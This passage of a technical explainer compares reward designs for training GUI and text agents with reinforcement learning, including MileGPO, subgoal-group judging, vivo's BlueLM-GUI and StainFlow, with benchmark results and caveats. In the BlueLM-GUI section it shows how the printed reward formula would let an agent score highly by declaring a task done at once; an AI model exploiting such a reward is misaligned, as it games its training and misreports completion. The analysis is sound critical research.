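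The published gains come from Qwen2.5-1.5B on two text environments. GraphGPO, an earlier method, uses the same kind of map but gives credit only for being a few steps from a successful end.

| Method | ALFWorld, unfamiliar tasks | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GiGPO | 90.2% | 76.2% |
| GraphGPO | 91.5% | 74.8% |
| MileGPO, all milestones weighted equally | 89.7% | 73.8% |
| MileGPO, weighted by score | 90.9% | 77.2% |
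| MileGPO, with the closer checks | 94.6% | 78.6% |

Adding unweighted milestones did worse than using GraphGPO's distances alone on both benchmarks. On ALFWorld, MileGPO beat GraphGPO only with the closer checks, and then by about four of the 134 tasks. Each method had one training run. The GraphGPO paper reports 78.7% on WebShop, about the same as MileGPO, so MileGPO's gain there depends on which GraphGPO result it is compared with.

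In these environments, about 74% of steps started from a state that several attempts shared. But desktop screenshots rarely repeat exactly, because clocks, adverts and window positions change, so a GUI trainer has to decide when two screens count as the same.

Two GUI projects have tried assigning credit without a fixed milestone list. *UI-Voyager* (2026) looks for points where a successful and a failed attempt show the same screen but take different actions, and trains the agent to copy the successful attempt's action. *ClawGUI* (2026) reports that replacing GRPO with GiGPO raised success on MobileWorld, a phone benchmark, from 14.5% to 17.1%. Those percentages match 17 and 20 of 117 tasks, so the gain is probably three tasks.

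### Grouping steps by what the agent tried to do

Shang and colleagues let the run itself determine the subgoals. Their judge, Qwen3.6-27B, works in five stages:

1. It reads the instruction and the agent's text, and divides the run into consecutive groups of steps, each with one apparent subgoal. The subgoal describes what the agent attempted, which may be wrong or unnecessary.
2. For each group, it writes down what the instruction requires and a sensible way to achieve it. The agent may use another way.
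3. It examines the screenshots and gives every action two labels, one for whether the action worked and one for whether it helped the subgoal.
4. It labels each group in the same way, according to whether the agent completed the subgoal and whether this helped the task.
5. It revises the group labels after reading the conclusions about all the groups.

A completed action scores 1.0 if it is a milestone, 0.8 if it is useful and efficient, 0.6 if it is useful but inefficient, 0.4 if it is exploratory, 0.2 if it is redundant and 0 if it is harmful. A failed action always scores 0. Groups use the same scale, and the reward for a step is

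r = action score × (0.1 + 0.9 × group score)

An efficient action earns 0.8 in a group that scores 1.0, but only 0.22 in a redundant group. If the agent in the sales task filters the rows to the southern region, the filter works but is harmful, so the step earns nothing.

In one failed run, the agent had to turn on Chrome's Do Not Track setting and never did. It still earned credit for opening Settings and the privacy section, but none for declaring the task done.

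Shang and colleagues trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B on OSWorld tasks in Chrome, LibreOffice Impress and LibreOffice Calc, then tested each trained agent three times on 140 tasks. The agent trained with the outcome reward alone solved 30.4% on average, and the agent trained with the group-based reward added solved 34.5%. The gain is about six tasks, and results varied by more than that between individual tests. Training had included 75 of the 140 tasks. On the other 65, the average rose from about four solved tasks to six.

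Poorly chosen groups can lower the agent's score. On the 47 Impress tasks, the agent averaged 41.6% with the outcome reward alone, 43.3% with groups based on subgoals, and 38.1% with fixed windows of five screenshots. The gain from subgoal groups is less than one task, so it is weak evidence that they help, but the drop with fixed windows suggests that a process reward should not be added without testing it.

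The judge also mislabels many steps, consistent with the weakness at judging progress that OSWorld-Pro exposed. On the steps that people labelled for *SeekJudge*, it found 57.0% of the incorrect ones, and only 30.9% of the steps it flagged were incorrect. In a review of 65 errors on another benchmark, the most common cause, at 41.5%, was that the judge lacked knowledge of the application. In one run, it treated 3 January 2024 or 1 March 2024 as later than a date written 12/1/2024, and gave full marks for opening the wrong email.

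Scoring takes about 70,000 tokens per run. It barely slows training if done in the background. The system collected 87.9 runs per hour with background scoring and 92.3 without scoring.

### A count of subgoals and a rating for every action

The phone maker vivo uses a simpler reward, which its *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) describes. A language model judges each run and decides how many subgoals were necessary (N), how many the agent reached (D) and how many steps it took (T). The reward for the run is

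R = 0.5 × D/N + 0.5 × N/T

The first half measures progress and the second penalises detours. The judge also rates each action +1 if it was necessary, 0 if it was harmless but useless, and −1 if it pushed the task off course. Training compares R with the R values of the other attempts at the task, compares each action's rating with the other ratings in the same run, and adds the two results.

In the near miss from the previous section, the agent reaches Markor's confirmation box but taps Cancel. It reaches three of four subgoals in six steps, so R = 0.71. If one other attempt succeeds in six steps (R = 0.83) and six attempts only open the app and scroll (R = 0.46), the near miss gets an advantage of +1.2 for the whole run. If the judge gives −1 to tapping Cancel and to declaring the task done, 0 to scrolling and +1 to the rest, the final advantage is about +2.2 for tapping delete and −0.1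 for tapping Cancel, so the ratings are just enough to stop the agent learning to cancel.

As printed, the formula for R favours short runs even if they achieve little, because its second term depends on the number of necessary subgoals rather than the number reached. An agent that opens Markor and immediately declares the task done scores 0.5 × 1/4 + 0.5 × 4/2 = 1.13, more than the successful run. The report mentions no cap, although the real system may have one. Using D/T in the second term would fix the problem.

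BlueLM-GUI, which has 35 billion parameters, solves 84.9% of AndroidWorld. The developers did not test it without the action ratings, so we don't know how much the ratings contributed. They did test changes to the judge, which at first made one overall judgement per run. When they had it check a set of specific conditions, each against a chosen screenshot, and judge every run five times, success on vivo's own benchmark of 150 phone tasks rose from 72.5% to 77.4%. They made both changes at once, so either could account for the gain.

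vivo also reuses failed runs in another way. In one example, the agent had to find headphones on two shopping apps, compare the prices and order the cheaper pair, but no payment method was set up. A model cut off the failed checkout and rewrote the request as a price comparison, which the agent had completed. The result is a correct example for the agent to imitate, with no need to decide how much the unfinished order was worth.

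### How the methods compare

Each gain in the table is over the baseline named next to it, which is not always the strongest one in the paper.

| Method | Needs | Credits | Tested on | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProgRM | Successful runs of the training tasks | Rises in predicted progress | WikiHow app, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.7 points over a learned outcome model |
| StainFlow | A vision-language judge | Visible entities and verified key steps | AndroidWorld, Qwen3-VL-8B | 8.0 points over the outcome reward |
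| MileGPO | Many attempts at one task, some successful, with recurring states | Moves towards milestones and away from traps | ALFWorld and WebShop, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.1 and 3.8 points over GraphGPO |
| Adaptive groups | A vision-language judge | Actions that work and help a useful subgoal | OSWorld, UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 4.1 points over the outcome reward |
| BlueLM-GUI | A judge and many attempts at one task | Subgoals reached, short runs and necessary actions | AndroidWorld and vivo's benchmark, 35B model | Not measured |

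The methods also differ in what they can learn when all attempts at a task fail. StainFlow and the adaptive groups still give some steps more credit than others, because their judges don't need a successful attempt. ProgRM can too, once its model has learned to predict progress. When every attempt fails, MileGPO has no milestones and can only discourage states the agent keeps returning to. BlueLM-GUI's trainer drops groups of attempts that all failed or adds an earlier success to them.

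Most of these gains can't be ranked against each other. StainFlow and BlueLM-GUI are both tested on AndroidWorld, but one agent has 8 billion parameters and the other has 35 billion and extensive earlier training on phone tasks. MileGPO and BEACON use the same base model and are both tested on ALFWorld and WebShop, where MileGPO scores about three points higher. But GiGPO, which both papers include, scores 4 points higher on ALFWorld and 11 points higher on WebShop in MileGPO's paper than in BEACON's. The difference due to set-up is therefore larger than MileGPO's lead over BEACON.

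Two comparisons are more direct. Hao and colleagues trained the same agent with StainFlow and with the simplified milestone rewards, and StainFlow did slightly better. Shang and colleagues tested their judge against StainFlow on steps that people had labelled as right or wrong, using Qwen3.6-27B for both. Their judge was correct on 81.2% of the steps and StainFlow on 62.1%. This test puts StainFlow at a disadvantage because StainFlow gives low rewards to routine steps even when they are correct. The test also measures how accurately each method labels steps, not how well an agent trains on its rewards. None of the five papers trains an agent with more than one of these five rewards.
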